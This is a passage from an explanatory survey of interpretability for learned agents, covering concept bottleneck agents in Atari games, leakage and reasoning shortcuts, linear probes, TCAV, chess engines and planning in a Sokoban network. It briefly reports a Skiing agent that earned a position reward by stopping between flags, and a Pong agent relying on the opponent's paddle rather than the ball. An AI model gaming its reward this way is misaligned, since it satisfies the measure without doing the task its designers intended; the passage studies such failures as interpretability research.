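In 2023, Zabounidis and others applied the concept bottleneck to teams of agents with concept policy models. An optional "residual" layer passes extra, unnamed information to the part that selects the action. *LICORICE* (2024) reduces the human labelling work and can get labels from a vision-language model instead, according to *CDE* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2025).

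Delfosse and colleagues built agents called SCoBots (Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents) for nine Atari games. A SCoBot works in stages:

1. It lists the objects on the screen with properties such as position and size.
2. It applies fixed formulas to them to compute relations such as distance and speed.
3. It selects an action from these values. A small neural network learns to do this first, and the researchers then convert it into a decision tree.

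Here the tree replaces the small network, so its conditions select the action, whereas a tree fitted to a finished policy only imitates that policy.

The table compares average returns over three training runs. "Guided" means that a person removed concepts that seemed irrelevant and, in some games, added rewards. The unrestricted policy is a standard network that takes pixels as input.

| Game | SCoBot, unguided | SCoBot, guided | Unrestricted policy |
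|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 5,080 | 5,043 | 2,127 |
| Bowling | 107 | 137 | 102 |
| Boxing | 97 | 69 | 90 |
| Freeway | 32.8 | 32.9 | 33.6 |
| Kangaroo | 2,777 | 4,050 | 790 |
| Pong | 17.2 | 17.5 | 16.4 |
| Seaquest | 1,055 | 2,411 | 837 |
| Skiing | −23,004 | −6,530 | −23,004 |
| Tennis | 2.4 | 0.0 | −0.9 |

So the bottleneck reduced performance little or not at all here, but the comparison favoured the SCoBots because they got their objects from a program that reads the console's memory almost perfectly, while the pixel network had to learn to interpret the screen image. The pixel network also scored much higher under an older version of the game settings, with less randomness in the controls and capped training rewards, reaching 13,297 in Kangaroo and 10,433 in Asterix. The researchers also simulated imperfect vision for the SCoBots, with 5 per cent of objects missed and positions off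 by a few pixels. The agents still learned comparable policies in every game except Kangaroo, although these versions kept the small neural network instead of the tree.

### The fault in Pong

In Pong, each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. The unguided SCoBot's tree chose its moves from the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. This works because the computer opponent follows the ball so closely that the vertical positions of its paddle and the ball have a correlation of 0.996. The ball also flickers on the screen, which makes the opponent's paddle the more reliable signal.

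Delfosse and colleagues then made the opponent invisible while it kept playing. The scores of both the SCoBot and the pixel networks fell to the level of random play. Importance maps of the pixel networks had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looked sensible. After the researchers removed the opponent from the SCoBot's list of objects and retrained the SCoBot, it played well whether or not the opponent was visible.

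This is good evidence for the bottleneck. The explanation accurately described the computation, a person could see what was wrong with the computation, and the repair was to remove one item from a list. But someone still had to recognise the fault, because the agent's good scores didn't reveal it.

Readable concepts also make it easy to write new rewards, but as with other rewards, an agent can earn them without doing the intended task. In Skiing, the researchers first rewarded the agent for its position relative to the next pair of flags. The agent learned to stop between the flags, so they added a reward for speed.

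### Choosing concepts that matter for decisions

A bottleneck needs a short list of concepts so that people can read it, but each omitted concept could make two important situations look the same to the agent. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (Raman, Milani and Fang, 2026) describes a way to choose the list automatically from a larger vocabulary. A concept counts as relevant if removing it would make the agent confuse states that need different actions.

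To measure this, they use Q(s, a), the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. Later rewards count for less, by a factor γ per step. The distance between two states is the largest difference in Q for any action:

D(s, s′) = maxₐ |Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a)|

The error of a list, ε, is the largest distance between two states with the same description. If Q comes from the best possible policy, the best policy that uses only the list loses at most 2ε / (1 − γ)² in value.

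Their example has four states in a ring. The agent can stay or move one step either way, and it earns 1 per step in states 1 and 3 and nothing in states 2 and 4. Suppose the list has room for one concept. "Even-numbered" groups state 1 with 3 and 2 with 4, so the agent can stay in the odd states and move out of the even ones, for an average value of 9.5. "Multiple of three" groups states 1, 2 and 4 together. The agent has to move in all three, even though it should stay in state 1, so the average drops to 9.1.

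These values fit γ = 0.9, and with that γ the guarantee is loose. For "multiple of three", ε is 1.9, so the formula limits the loss to 380, while the largest actual loss is 0.9. The formula is therefore more useful for ranking lists than for predicting performance.

The selection program estimates Q and samples states using a policy that someone has already trained. It then looks for the list that leaves the smallest total distance between states it fails to separate. The list must also separate at least 75 per cent of the pairs in which the policy chooses different actions. (The proof that the program finds the smallest ε assumes a further constraint, which the researchers dropped in the experiments because it was too pessimistic.)

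They tested the program on five tasks, keeping a quarter of the concepts, and compared it with random selection and two simple rules. With perfect concept predictors, the program's reward beat the best alternative by 159 per cent in balancing a pole, 44 per cent in simulated insulin dosing, 28 per cent in a grid world with a key and a door, and 5 per cent in Boxing. It did poorly in Pong, though with imperfect predictors it did well there too. Selection also made human corrections more useful. After a simulated person corrected a random half of the concepts, reward was 87 per cent higher than with the best alternative in the grid world, but only 0.5 per cent higher in Boxing.

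Another test used a bird-recognition dataset with 312 concepts, from which people had picked the 112 that researchers usually use. The program picked the same 112, but a simple rule that keeps the concepts whose values vary most did too, so the test provides little evidence about the new criterion.

A program like this probably wouldn't have caught the fault in Pong. The opponent's paddle moves with the ball, so it separates states almost as well, and nothing in the criterion favours the ball.

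### Leakage

A list of named concepts restricts what an agent can base its decision on only if each concept's score carries no information beyond that concept. A yes-or-no concept needs only two values, but a score between 0 and 1 can take 101 even when rounded to two decimal places, so it can carry much more information.

Leakage occurs when a concept's score carries information beyond whether the concept applies, and the decision layer uses it. Suppose joint training gives the delivery robot a score for "door locked". People read a score above 0.5 as "locked", but the decision layer makes the robot fetch the key if the score is above 0.85.

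| Door | Lamp over the key rack | Score for "door locked" | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| locked | lit | 0.95 | fetch the key |
| locked | off | 0.75 | go to the door |
| unlocked | lit | 0.25 | go to the door |
| unlocked | off | 0.05 | go to the door |

The concept is right in every row, so its accuracy is 100 per cent. But when the door is locked, what the robot does depends on the lamp, even though none of the concepts is about a lamp. The robot's explanation for its choice in the top row would be that the door is locked, but the door is also locked in the row below, where the robot acts differently.

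Joint training can easily produce such scores. With the usual logarithmic penalty, a locked door adds 0.05 to the concept error at a score of 0.95 and 0.29 at a score of 0.75. Using the score to pass on the lamp's state therefore adds only 0.24 × λ to the training loss, and training will favour it if that information increases the robot's reward by more than that. Sequential training allows leakage too. If the lamp lights up the lock, the predictor will give more confident scores when the lamp is on, and the decision layer can learn to use that difference. In independent training, the decision layer is trained only on true concept values, so it can't learn to use the extra information, although it may still respond to it by accident.

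The most direct remedy is to round every score to 0 or 1 before the decision. Both locked rows then become 1, and the robot has to act the same way in both. But rounding also discards uncertainty, so a robot that is 51 per cent sure the gripper is empty will act as if it were certain, when it might have done better to look again. Rounding also blocks the small adjustments by which networks normally learn, so the two parts need separate training or some approximation. And a network can still pass extra information through the rounded values by getting some of them wrong, for example by reporting "unlocked" whenever the lamp is off, although someone with labelled images to check against can detect this as concept error.

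An engineer can test for leakage in several ways:

- Replace the scores with the true concept values and count how many decisions change. In the second row, changing 0.75 to 1 merely confirms what the network already reported, yet the robot now fetches the key. This test needs concept labels.
- Take states where the concept has the same true value and try to predict something else from the score. Among the locked doors in the table, the score reveals the state of the lamp every time. Someone has to think of the lamp first, though.
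- Compare the agent's reward with and without rounding. This needs neither labels nor suspects, but a drop in reward might only mean that the agent was making good use of its uncertainty.

The residual layer in concept policy models lets through information that the concepts don't capture. This is more transparent than leakage, because people know the concepts don't fully explain the agent's decisions, but it gives up the bottleneck's intended guarantee that the agent decides only through the named concepts.

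### Reasoning shortcuts

A concept can also have the wrong meaning altogether. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2026) surveys reasoning shortcuts, in which a network gives correct answers that obey a symbolic rule but attaches the rule's concepts to the wrong things.

Take a corridor light with a switch at each end. The light is on when exactly one switch is up, which in logic is y = c₁ XOR c₂. A network sees pictures of the two switches and has to report whether each one is up (1) or down (0). A fixed XOR rule then computes the state of the light, and training tells the network only whether the rule's answer was correct. Suppose the network learns to read both switches upside down:

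| True switches | Light | Network's reading | XOR of the reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | off | 1, 1 | 0 (off) |
| 0, 1 | on | 1, 0 | 1 (on) |
| 1, 0 | on | 0, 1 | 1 (on) |
| 1, 1 | off | 0, 0 | 0 (off) |

The answers are all correct even though every concept reading is wrong. More data won't help, because the table already covers all the cases. Rounding won't help, because the readings are already exact zeros and ones. A leakage test won't find the problem, because a perfectly inverted reading carries no extra information.

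Correcting a single concept does expose the shortcut. In the second row, the switches are 0 and 1, but the network outputs 1 and 0. If a person corrects the first value to 0, the rule receives 0 and 0 and wrongly predicts that the light is off.

The number of shortcuts depends on the rule and the network. If the network processes both switches together, there are 256 ways to map the four true combinations to reported ones. Sixteen of these always give the right answer, and one of the 16 is the correct mapping, so the other 15 are shortcuts. If the network has to read each switch separately, the only shortcut is to invert both. Even that would fail if the task were to count the switches that are up, because the network would report 2 when both were down.

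Marconato and colleagues also give an example where this is dangerous. A car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A network that reports pedestrians as red lights will always stop when it should, though its explanations will include red lights that aren't there. If engineers reuse the network in an ambulance that is allowed to pass red lights in an emergency, the ambulance will drive on when there are pedestrians in the road.

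The same thing can happen to agents that learn from rewards. Umili and others studied tasks such as collecting a pickaxe and a gem, in either order, before going to a door. An agent can swap the meanings of "pickaxe" and "gem" and still complete the task correctly. They found a very large number of such shortcuts in the kinds of task researchers commonly use. The swaps did not harm learning on a single task, but they can cause trouble when the agent applies its concepts to a new one.

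Most concept bottlenecks also learn the decision rule, so the concepts and the rule can both be wrong in ways that cancel out during training. Suppose a network must output 1 if the sum of two digits is odd and 0 if it is even, and training never includes an even digit followed by an odd one. The network could map every even digit to 0 and every odd digit to 1, then subtract the second value from the first. This gives the right answer on every training example, but gives −1 instead of 1 on the missing combination.

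### The price of labels

Training on labelled concepts as well as answers, called concept supervision, can prevent shortcuts. In the light-switch example, a single labelled picture of a switch that is up would rule out the inversion, if the network reads each switch separately. But in the worst case, someone has to label every combination of concepts, because a flexible network could fit the labelled combinations and still misread the others. Ten yes-or-no concepts have 1,024 combinations, and twenty have more than a million.

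In results compiled by Marconato and colleagues, concept supervision removed all shortcuts in the arithmetic and logic tests but not in the driving test. When the network also learns the rule, it can learn a wrong rule even if its concepts are accurate. Language and vision models could supply cheap labels, but these models make mistakes even on basic visual concepts.

Some remedies need fewer concept labels. If a network has to compute both the sum and the product of the same digits, fewer wrong readings of those digits fit all the answers. Engineers can also train five to ten concept predictors that all give the right answers, while encouraging them to differ in the concepts they predict. Concepts they disagree on are suspect, so people can label those first. This method warns users about shortcuts but doesn't remove them.

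### Is the restriction worth it?

Pong gives some support to Langley's demand that agents decide transparently from the start, because the tree exposed a fault that the importance maps had not revealed. Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026), in *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, make a similar demand of networks in general. They want explanations to consist of the quantities that directly produce the prediction through a simple operation such as a weighted sum. But they doubt that learned concepts can serve as these quantities, because naming a learned feature is partly subjective.

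Their own networks build the prediction from features that the user specifies, each with a weight that the network computes for that image. In the tests, the features were pixels. This avoids the naming problem, but the explanation, like a saliency map, only marks locations. One version classified images of simple shapes accurately using weights that located the shapes hardly better than chance, so the explanations that produced its answers were useless to a reader.

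The usual objection to bottlenecks is that a fixed vocabulary limits performance. In Raman and colleagues' experiments, a pole-balancing agent with two concepts scored no more than 38 out of 100, however accurate the concepts were. With three concepts and 95 per cent accuracy, it scored 77. In Pong and insulin dosing, 95 per cent accuracy was not enough for near-optimal reward. Delfosse and colleagues acknowledge that lists of objects don't capture the maze in Ms. Pac-Man. Removing relations such as distance made their decision trees perform worse in six of the nine games, whereas a neural network could mostly recover those relations itself.

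Mao and colleagues loosen the restriction for robot arms. A vision model outlines the object relevant to the task, and the policy learns to reproduce that outline as a side task while still using all of its visual input to choose actions. In most of their simulated tasks, this worked better than giving the policy the imperfect outlines as an extra input. But it makes the policy's actions harder to explain, since the policy can outline a microwave handle correctly and still base its action on something else.

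A strict bottleneck makes most sense for tasks where a short list of concepts covers nearly everything that should affect the decision, and people have the resources to label those concepts. Insulin dosing might qualify, because its inputs are already a few quantities that doctors understand. The bottleneck probably wouldn't suit a household robot, because nobody can list in advance everything the robot will need to detect.

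A concept agent could still help engineers examine an unrestricted one. In Pong, researchers got the idea of hiding the opponent from reading the SCoBot's tree, and that test revealed the same fault in the pixel networks. But two agents can learn different shortcuts, so finding sensible rules in a concept agent is no evidence that a pixel network trained on the same task has sensible rules.

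## How can one test whether a network represents and uses a concept?

Hiding the opponent in Pong tested the pixel networks without examining their activations. Researchers can also look for a concept in a network's activations, then change those activations and see whether the agent behaves differently.

### Reading a concept with a linear probe

To build a linear probe, a researcher collects states where a concept holds and states where it doesn't, runs the network on each, and records the activations at one layer as a list, a. A fitting procedure then looks for weights w and a constant b that make w · a + b positive when the concept holds and negative when it doesn't. Fitting the probe doesn't change the network.

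In the earlier example, the network's two activations summed to 2 when the robot held the key and 0 when it didn't. A probe for "has the key" could therefore have the weights (1, 1) and the constant −1. The weights also give a direction, which researchers call a concept vector or concept activation vector. Moving the activations along (1, 1) makes them more like what they are when the robot holds the key. If a concept has several possible values, such as up, down, left and right, the probe has a vector for each and picks the value with the highest weighted sum.

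Researchers deliberately keep probes simple. If the camera image shows whether the gripper holds the key, a powerful enough probe could work out the answer from the raw pixels, and no layer can add information that the input lacks. But a layer can put information into a form that a simple probe, such as a linear one, can pick up. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, give the analogy of scrambling or encrypting a picture, which keeps the information but makes it much harder to get at.

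### Sensitivity along a concept vector

In 2018, Kim and others introduced TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), which measures how a small step along a concept vector changes the network's output:

S(x) = ∇h(a) · v

Here a is the list of activations for the input x, v is the concept vector scaled to length 1, and h is the rest of the network, which turns the activations into a score for one output. The gradient ∇h(a) lists how fast that score rises as each activation increases. If S is positive, moving the activations slightly in the direction of the concept vector raises the score.

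For example, two robots' networks might have the same two activations but compute the score for going to the door differently. The vector for "has the key" is about (0.71, 0.71).

| Score for going to the door | Gradient | Sensitivity to "has the key" |
|---|---|---|
| first activation + second activation | (1, 1) | about 1.4 |
| first activation − second activation | (1, −1) | 0 |

The same probe decodes "has the key" perfectly from both networks. But in the second network, the score is 2 when the robot carries a parcel and 0 when it doesn't, whether or not it has the key. The second network therefore contains information about the key but doesn't use it to compute this score.

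The gradient is the same for every input in this example but varies in a real network, so the TCAV score is the share of example inputs for which S is positive. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) calculated this score for the concept "dog" in ResNet50, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, 117 of them dog breeds. A step towards "dog" raised the probability of a dog breed for about 70 per cent of inputs. For most other classes the figure was close to 50 per cent, as expected for an irrelevant concept.

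A TCAV score ignores how large S is, and S describes only a very small step, so a score of 70 per cent doesn't mean that the concept settled 70 per cent of the decisions. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) object in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* that sensitivity can't show whether a concept was necessary or sufficient for an output. To test that, they erase concepts from the activations and see whether the output changes.

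Erasing one concept at a time can miss a cause when another cause is enough to produce the output by itself, as with the door that was both slow and locked. Canizales and colleagues therefore search for the smallest sets of concepts whose removal changes the output, and the smallest sets that preserve it when all other concepts in the vocabulary are removed. For some correctly classified pictures of ships, "harbour" alone was enough to preserve the output, so the network could have recognised those ships by their surroundings. The method depends on erasing concepts without affecting the others, but in practice removing one can also change the strength of others.

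### Decoded, represented, used

Suppose a switch in the key rack turns the yellow lamp off when someone lifts the key. A probe trained in that building could read "has the key" with perfect accuracy from activations that respond only to the lamp. So it helps to separate three claims about a concept:

| Claim | What it means for "has the key" | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| The concept can be decoded | A probe can tell from the activations whether the robot has the key | Try the probe on new states |
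| The network represents the concept as such | The activations carry information about the key rather than the lamp, and the network did the work of extracting it | Lift the key while keeping the lamp lit; train the same kind of probe on the raw input and on an untrained network |
| The network uses the concept | Changing these activations changes the robot's actions in the way the concept predicts | Intervene on the activations |

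The other tests are still needed after an intervention succeeds. Suppose the probe has found whether the lamp is on, and the robot goes to the door whenever the lamp is off. Pushing the activations along the probe's vector will then send the robot to the door. An engineer would see the behaviour expected from a robot that "has the key" and could easily mislabel its cause.

### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

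McGrath and colleagues wanted to know whether AlphaZero, which learned chess only by playing against itself, contained human concepts. They took most of their concepts from Stockfish 8, a chess engine that scores positions using human-written formulas for things like king safety, threats and mobility. They added 116 of their own, such as whether a player has a fork or a pin.

They then took positions from 100,000 human games and trained probes for every concept, at each of the network's 20 layers and at many points in training. Each layer has 16,384 activations, so the fitting procedure penalised probes for relying on many of them. For comparison, they also trained probes to predict the concepts from the raw board, and others to predict random numbers instead of a concept. For concepts with a numerical value they report r², which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for a probe that does no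 better than always predicting the average.

Probes predicted many concepts more accurately from the inner layers than from the board. For Stockfish's overall score, r² passed 0.75 at the tenth layer after 64,000 training steps. Probes began to predict many concepts at around 32,000 steps, when the network's opening moves were also changing quickly. Probes for whether the opponent threatened checkmate improved from layer to layer, which suggests that the network calculates some of the opponent's possible moves before any search begins. A second training run gave similar results.

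Other concepts became harder to read in later layers. In the trained network, probes for threats did best at an early layer and much worse at later ones. The researchers suggest that later layers use this information and then discard it, or store it in a form that a linear probe can't read. A probe applied only to the last layer could therefore miss a concept that the network used earlier. Some concepts, many of them about pawns, were hard to read at any layer.

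In 12 of its largest errors, the probe for Stockfish's score rated the position as better for White than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's search handles exchanges of pieces, so its formula doesn't have to account for them, while AlphaZero's network has to look ahead a little. The probe had apparently picked up AlphaZero's own assessment of the position, which usually agrees with Stockfish's. So a probe can decode a concept fairly well even if the network doesn't represent exactly that concept.

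McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their method finds correlations and that a probe can't distinguish a concept from something that accompanies it. Testing the probe on new positions doesn't resolve this, because whatever accompanies the concept is present there too. They also see no clear r² threshold above which a concept counts as present.

They considered interventions but saw two difficulties. Changing the board usually changes several concepts at once. For example, a pinned queen can't move out of danger without exposing its king to check. Changing the activations avoids this, but may put the network into a state that never occurs in play, where its output means little. They found that material was the main predictor of AlphaZero's evaluations early in training and that king safety and mobility became important later, but this is also a correlation.

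### Why an accurate probe can mislead

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues measured how far a probe can get without the concept it is supposed to detect. They used ResNet50 and 148 everyday concepts, such as "horse" and "car":

1. They trained an ordinary probe on 50 pictures with a horse and 50 without.
2. They ran it on more pictures without horses and collected 50 in which it wrongly detected one.
3. They trained a second probe to separate these false alarms from other pictures without horses. It never saw a horse.
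4. They tested both probes on the same new pictures, half of which contained horses.

Across all the concepts, the ordinary probes were right 81 per cent of the time and the probes made without examples of the concept 74 per cent, where guessing would have given 50. The two kinds of probe also pointed in similar directions. Their average cosine similarity was 0.62, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated ones. For comparison, the probes for "sink" and "toilet", which tend to appear in the same rooms, had a similarity of 0.44.

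The researchers then replaced the background of each test picture with a random one. The accuracy of ordinary probes fell from 83 to 55 per cent. Probes trained to match the outline of the object started lower but fell less, from 63 to 59 per cent. The ordinary probes clearly relied on the background, although the network may also process objects differently in such odd-looking pictures, which could explain part of the drop.

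With so few examples and so many activations, a huge number of weightings fit the training pictures perfectly, and nothing makes the procedure choose one that detects the horse rather than the pasture. The chess probes had at least 50,000 training positions each, so accidental patterns are much less of a problem. But more positions don't help to distinguish two features that nearly always occur together in human games.

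Choosing the layer where a probe scores best may give a worse concept vector for an intervention. Probes are generally more accurate in later layers, but in several late layers, a step towards "dog" had no special effect on the dog breeds.

### Does a Sokoban network form plans?

The most thorough tests so far use the puzzle game Sokoban. In the version tested, an agent must push four boxes onto four targets in an eight-by-eight grid with walls. It can't pull boxes, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In 2019, Guez and others built a network for such puzzles called DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM). It learned by reinforcement, with no built-in model of the game or search procedure. Yet it rivals agents that plan explicitly, and it solves more puzzles when given extra time before its first move.

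Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether such an agent forms plans internally. They count an agent as planning if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on the result. They guessed that a plan in Sokoban would consist of two concepts, each of which has a value for every square:

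- Agent approach direction is the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square.
- Box push direction is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square.

Each can be up, down, left, right or never. They describe what the agent will do rather than what is on the board, so the researchers could label a state only after watching the rest of the game.

The network has three layers and runs through all of them three times, called ticks, before each move. Each layer has a memory with 32 activations for each square of the board. A probe for one square used only that square's 32 activations, so it had 160 weights, too few to work out a route by itself. The researchers compared these probes with others trained on the raw board. Because the right answer for most squares is "never", they used a score that gives all five answers equal weight.

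The probes on the network's memory did far better than those on the raw board. Adding the eight neighbouring squares to the input helped the raw-board probes a lot but made little difference to the memory probes, so the network seems to store its plan for a square at that square.

This baseline is useful but fairly weak. A probe that receives only nine squares of the raw board has no information about a wall five squares away, while the network's memory for a square can already contain information from across the board. Beating the baseline therefore shows that the network has gathered relevant information, but not that the information takes the form of a plan.

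The effect of extra time is harder to explain away. The researchers made the agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 games, which gave it 15 more ticks. The probes' predictions of its later moves improved over these ticks. Since the board hadn't changed, the improvement must have come from the network's own computation. Bush and colleagues interpret this improvement as the plan getting better. The score measures how well the decoded plan matches what the agent later does, so it would also rise if the agent were settling on a mediocre route. But in the first 50 million steps of training, the concepts became readable at about the same time as the agent began to solve more puzzles when given extra time, which fits their interpretation.

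The decoded plans look like a search when drawn on the board as arrows. Several paths grow at once, forward from boxes and backward from targets. In some games the agent appears to try a direct route for a box, find it blocked, and switch to a longer one. These are selected examples, which the researchers present as qualitative evidence.

### Making the agent take the long way round

To test whether the agent uses these concepts, Bush and colleagues built 400 levels, each with a short route and a long one. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route. They added the vector for "never" to the network's memory at squares on the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. An intervention counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The routes were for the agent itself in half of the levels and for a box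 in the other half.

| Layer changed | Agent's route, probe vectors | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors had about the same length as the probe vectors. They often worked too, presumably because any disturbance on the short route can make the agent avoid it, and their success varied greatly between sets. The result for boxes at the first layer is therefore rather weak, with success rates of 56 per cent for the probe vectors and 32 per cent for the random ones. The third-layer result, 81 per cent against 4, is convincing.

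McGrath and colleagues had worried that changing activations would produce incoherent behaviour. Here the agent still finished the level by a sensible route, and in the examples shown, the plan decoded afterwards also followed the new route. The agent therefore behaved as if it had a different plan. However, the experiment used only 25 distinct levels of each kind, plus rotations and reflections of them.

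### Reading the plan without a probe

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, studied another trained DRC network and found that they did not need probes. Each layer's memory has 32 channels, each with one activation per square. In many channels, a high activation on a square means the agent will push a box on that square in one particular direction, such as right. Other channels do the same for the agent's own movements. The researchers call these path channels.

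They sorted all 96 channels by hand. Of the 59 path channels, 20 are for boxes, 10 are for the agent and 29 combine several directions. Of the other 37, eight mostly mark targets, boxes or the agent, eight hold the next action, and 21 showed no pattern they could recognise.

To test this sorting, the researchers wiped what a group of channels had remembered from earlier steps but let those channels respond to the latest view of the board. Wiping the memory of the 59 path channels reduced the share of puzzles solved by 57.6 per cent, while wiping that of the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 per cent. Because there are more path channels, the researchers also wiped the memory of a random 37 of them, and the share still fell by 41.3 per cent. Most of the memory that matters for solving hard puzzles is therefore in the path channels, but the other channels also contribute.

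Changing the channels also changed the agent's moves. The researchers tried to make the agent take a different action at 10,000 points in its games. Changing the box channels succeeded in 86.3 per cent of cases and using a probe for box movements succeeded in 82.5 per cent, a gap small enough to be due to chance. For the agent's own movements, changing the channels succeeded in 53.2 per cent of cases and using a probe in 20.7 per cent, a clear difference. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that probes also give weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found the same fault in image probes, but in this network researchers can compare the probe with a better method, changing the channels directly.

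The 20.7 per cent is not directly comparable with Bush and colleagues' success rates of over 90 per cent, because the tests were different. Bush and colleagues steered the agent through whole levels designed to offer it two routes. Taufeeque and colleagues changed single moves in ordinary levels, including moves where the agent was pushing a box. The channels for the agent's own path have no effect on those moves. Taufeeque and colleagues got their best result, 99.7 per cent, from the channels that pass the next action to the output. But changing the last step before the output would alter the action in almost any network, so this result is weak evidence about planning.

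### How the plan grows

Because the plan is represented in identifiable channels, the researchers could examine the weights that connect them. In this kind of network, a square's new activation depends on the old activations in the three-by-three patch around it, which are multiplied by a small grid of weights called a kernel. The same kernel applies everywhere on the board.

Suppose a box stands on square 1 of a corridor and the target is on square 6, so the agent has to push right from squares 1 to 5. In a simplified version of the mechanism, the channel for pushing right develops like this:

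| Stage | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 | Square 4 | Square 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | active | – | – | – | active |
| After one extension | active | active | – | active | active |
| After two extensions | active | active | active | active | active |

First, one set of kernels detects boxes and targets in the picture and activates the squares beside or under them. Plan extension kernels then extend the path one square at a time, forward from the box and backward from the target. Other kernels move a path from one direction's channel to another's so that it can turn. These kernels have smaller weights, so paths tend to continue straight.

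The same kernels remove bad paths. If square 4 is a wall, the channel for pushing right gets a negative value on square 3. The backward kernel passes this value to square 2 and then to square 1, which cancels the path back to the box and lets another direction take over there. When two directions remain possible on one square, their channels suppress each other until only the stronger one stays active. To test this, the researchers set the weights between the two channels to zero on a level with two equally good routes, and both routes stayed active.

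They also used the mechanism to predict a change that would help the agent on larger boards. The network had trained only on ten-by-ten boards, and long paths fade before they connect. Making the extension kernels 1.4 times as strong let the agent solve a level on a forty-by-forty board.

The Sokoban agent usually takes the shorter of two routes because that route's two ends meet first. Its path channels don't record how long a path is, and Taufeeque and colleagues used this mechanism to make the agent take the longer route. The agent loses 0.1 points with every step, which may well explain why training produced the mechanism, but it doesn't compare the routes' penalties when it chooses. The explanation "the agent took this route because it is shorter and therefore loses fewer points" is plausible but misdescribes how the agent chooses.

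The researchers found the same kernels and the same competition between directions in four more networks they trained independently, so the mechanism isn't an accident of one training run. They describe their account as partial, and it leaves 21 channels unexplained. But it is accurate about the computation, because it identifies weights and predicts the effects of changing them.

### When the network finds the answer and drops it

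Even a concept that the network uses may not determine what it does. In 2024, Jenner and others studied Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine built on AlphaZero's design. They found that its network represents later moves of a winning line, and that disturbing those representations makes it less likely to choose the right first move. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) extends this finding to the seventh move. It also reports that probes can decode information about the second and fourth moves, but interventions show no clear effect, so it is uncertain whether the network uses that information.

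Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, examined which move the network would choose if its calculation stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which stopping at an intermediate layer would have given the winning move, but the final output was a different move. Looking ahead still seemed to work normally in these puzzles. Probes could read the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent in puzzles that the network solved, and disturbing that move's destination square still made the winning first move less likely.

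The late layers overrode the solution. They favour safe moves, and 87 per cent of these puzzles required a sacrifice. When the researchers changed the activations near the end of the network to reduce the weight given to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7 per cent of these puzzles. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change raised the success rate from 88.6 to about 92.4 per cent, though the network failed 129 puzzles it had solved before.

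These results concern the network without search. With enough search, the full engine finds the winning moves. Even so, the results show a limit on what an intervention proves. A researcher who correctly showed that Leela represents the winning line, and that this representation affects its choice, would still have predicted the wrong move in thousands of positions. To predict behaviour, a researcher also has to know what else affects the choice and how strongly.

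### How far does the Sokoban result carry?

Sokoban made it unusually easy to search the network for a plan. The board is a grid, and the DRC network has a separate set of activations for each square, so the researchers knew where to look for the plan for a given square. They would not know in advance where to look for a delivery robot's plan to fetch a key, because the camera's view shifts as the robot moves and the key may be out of sight when the plan forms.

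Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a different type of network that plays Sokoban, and in a DRC agent that plays a small version of Pac-Man, which is also a grid-based game. They say it is still an open question whether agents generally learn to plan across environments.

They also had to guess the two concepts in advance. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) provides an indirect check on how natural that guess was. Du and Chung gave teams of AI agents the trained Sokoban network and asked whether it forms plans, without revealing the findings or allowing web access. The agents chose their own concepts to probe. Du and Chung had divided the original paper into 11 findings, and the agents rediscovered an average of 8.33 of them, or 75.8 per cent. They did better with probes than with interventions and missed that the network plans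 from both ends. Two other automated research systems recovered only 6 to 19 per cent, apparently because they chose unsuitable concepts early on and couldn't build on them.

So the agents can find the right concepts without being told them, but a wrong choice at the start spoils everything that follows. The check isn't fully independent, because Chung also co-wrote the original paper. That paper was also public before the agents' underlying models were released, so the models may have learned about it in training.

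Language models have no board to match, and the evidence about them is patchier. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) reports that linear probes can detect whether an action in a plan is valid from such models' internal activations, most clearly from the middle layers onwards. This is close to detecting whether the action's preconditions hold, but a probe alone can't show that the model checks them before choosing an action.

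A probe for future words needs its own control, because some words are easy to guess. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) tested such probes on ordinary text and found that they did worse the further ahead the word was. At eight tokens (words or parts of words) ahead, they were hardly better than guesses based on how common each token is. If a probe does better than this on a particular task, the model may be preparing something specific. Interventions also provide some evidence of such preparation. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Lindsey and others found that Claude 3.5 Haiku represented a word for the end of a line of verse before writing the line, and that suppressing or replacing this word changed the line.

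A failed probe is even harder to interpret than a successful one, as work on the board game Othello shows. In 2023, Li and others trained a small language model to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, without showing it a board. They could read the position of every piece from the model's activations with nonlinear probes but not with linear ones, which left open whether the nonlinear probes had worked out the positions themselves. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) points out that nonlinear probes fail on an untrained network, so they must have relied on something the network learned in training.

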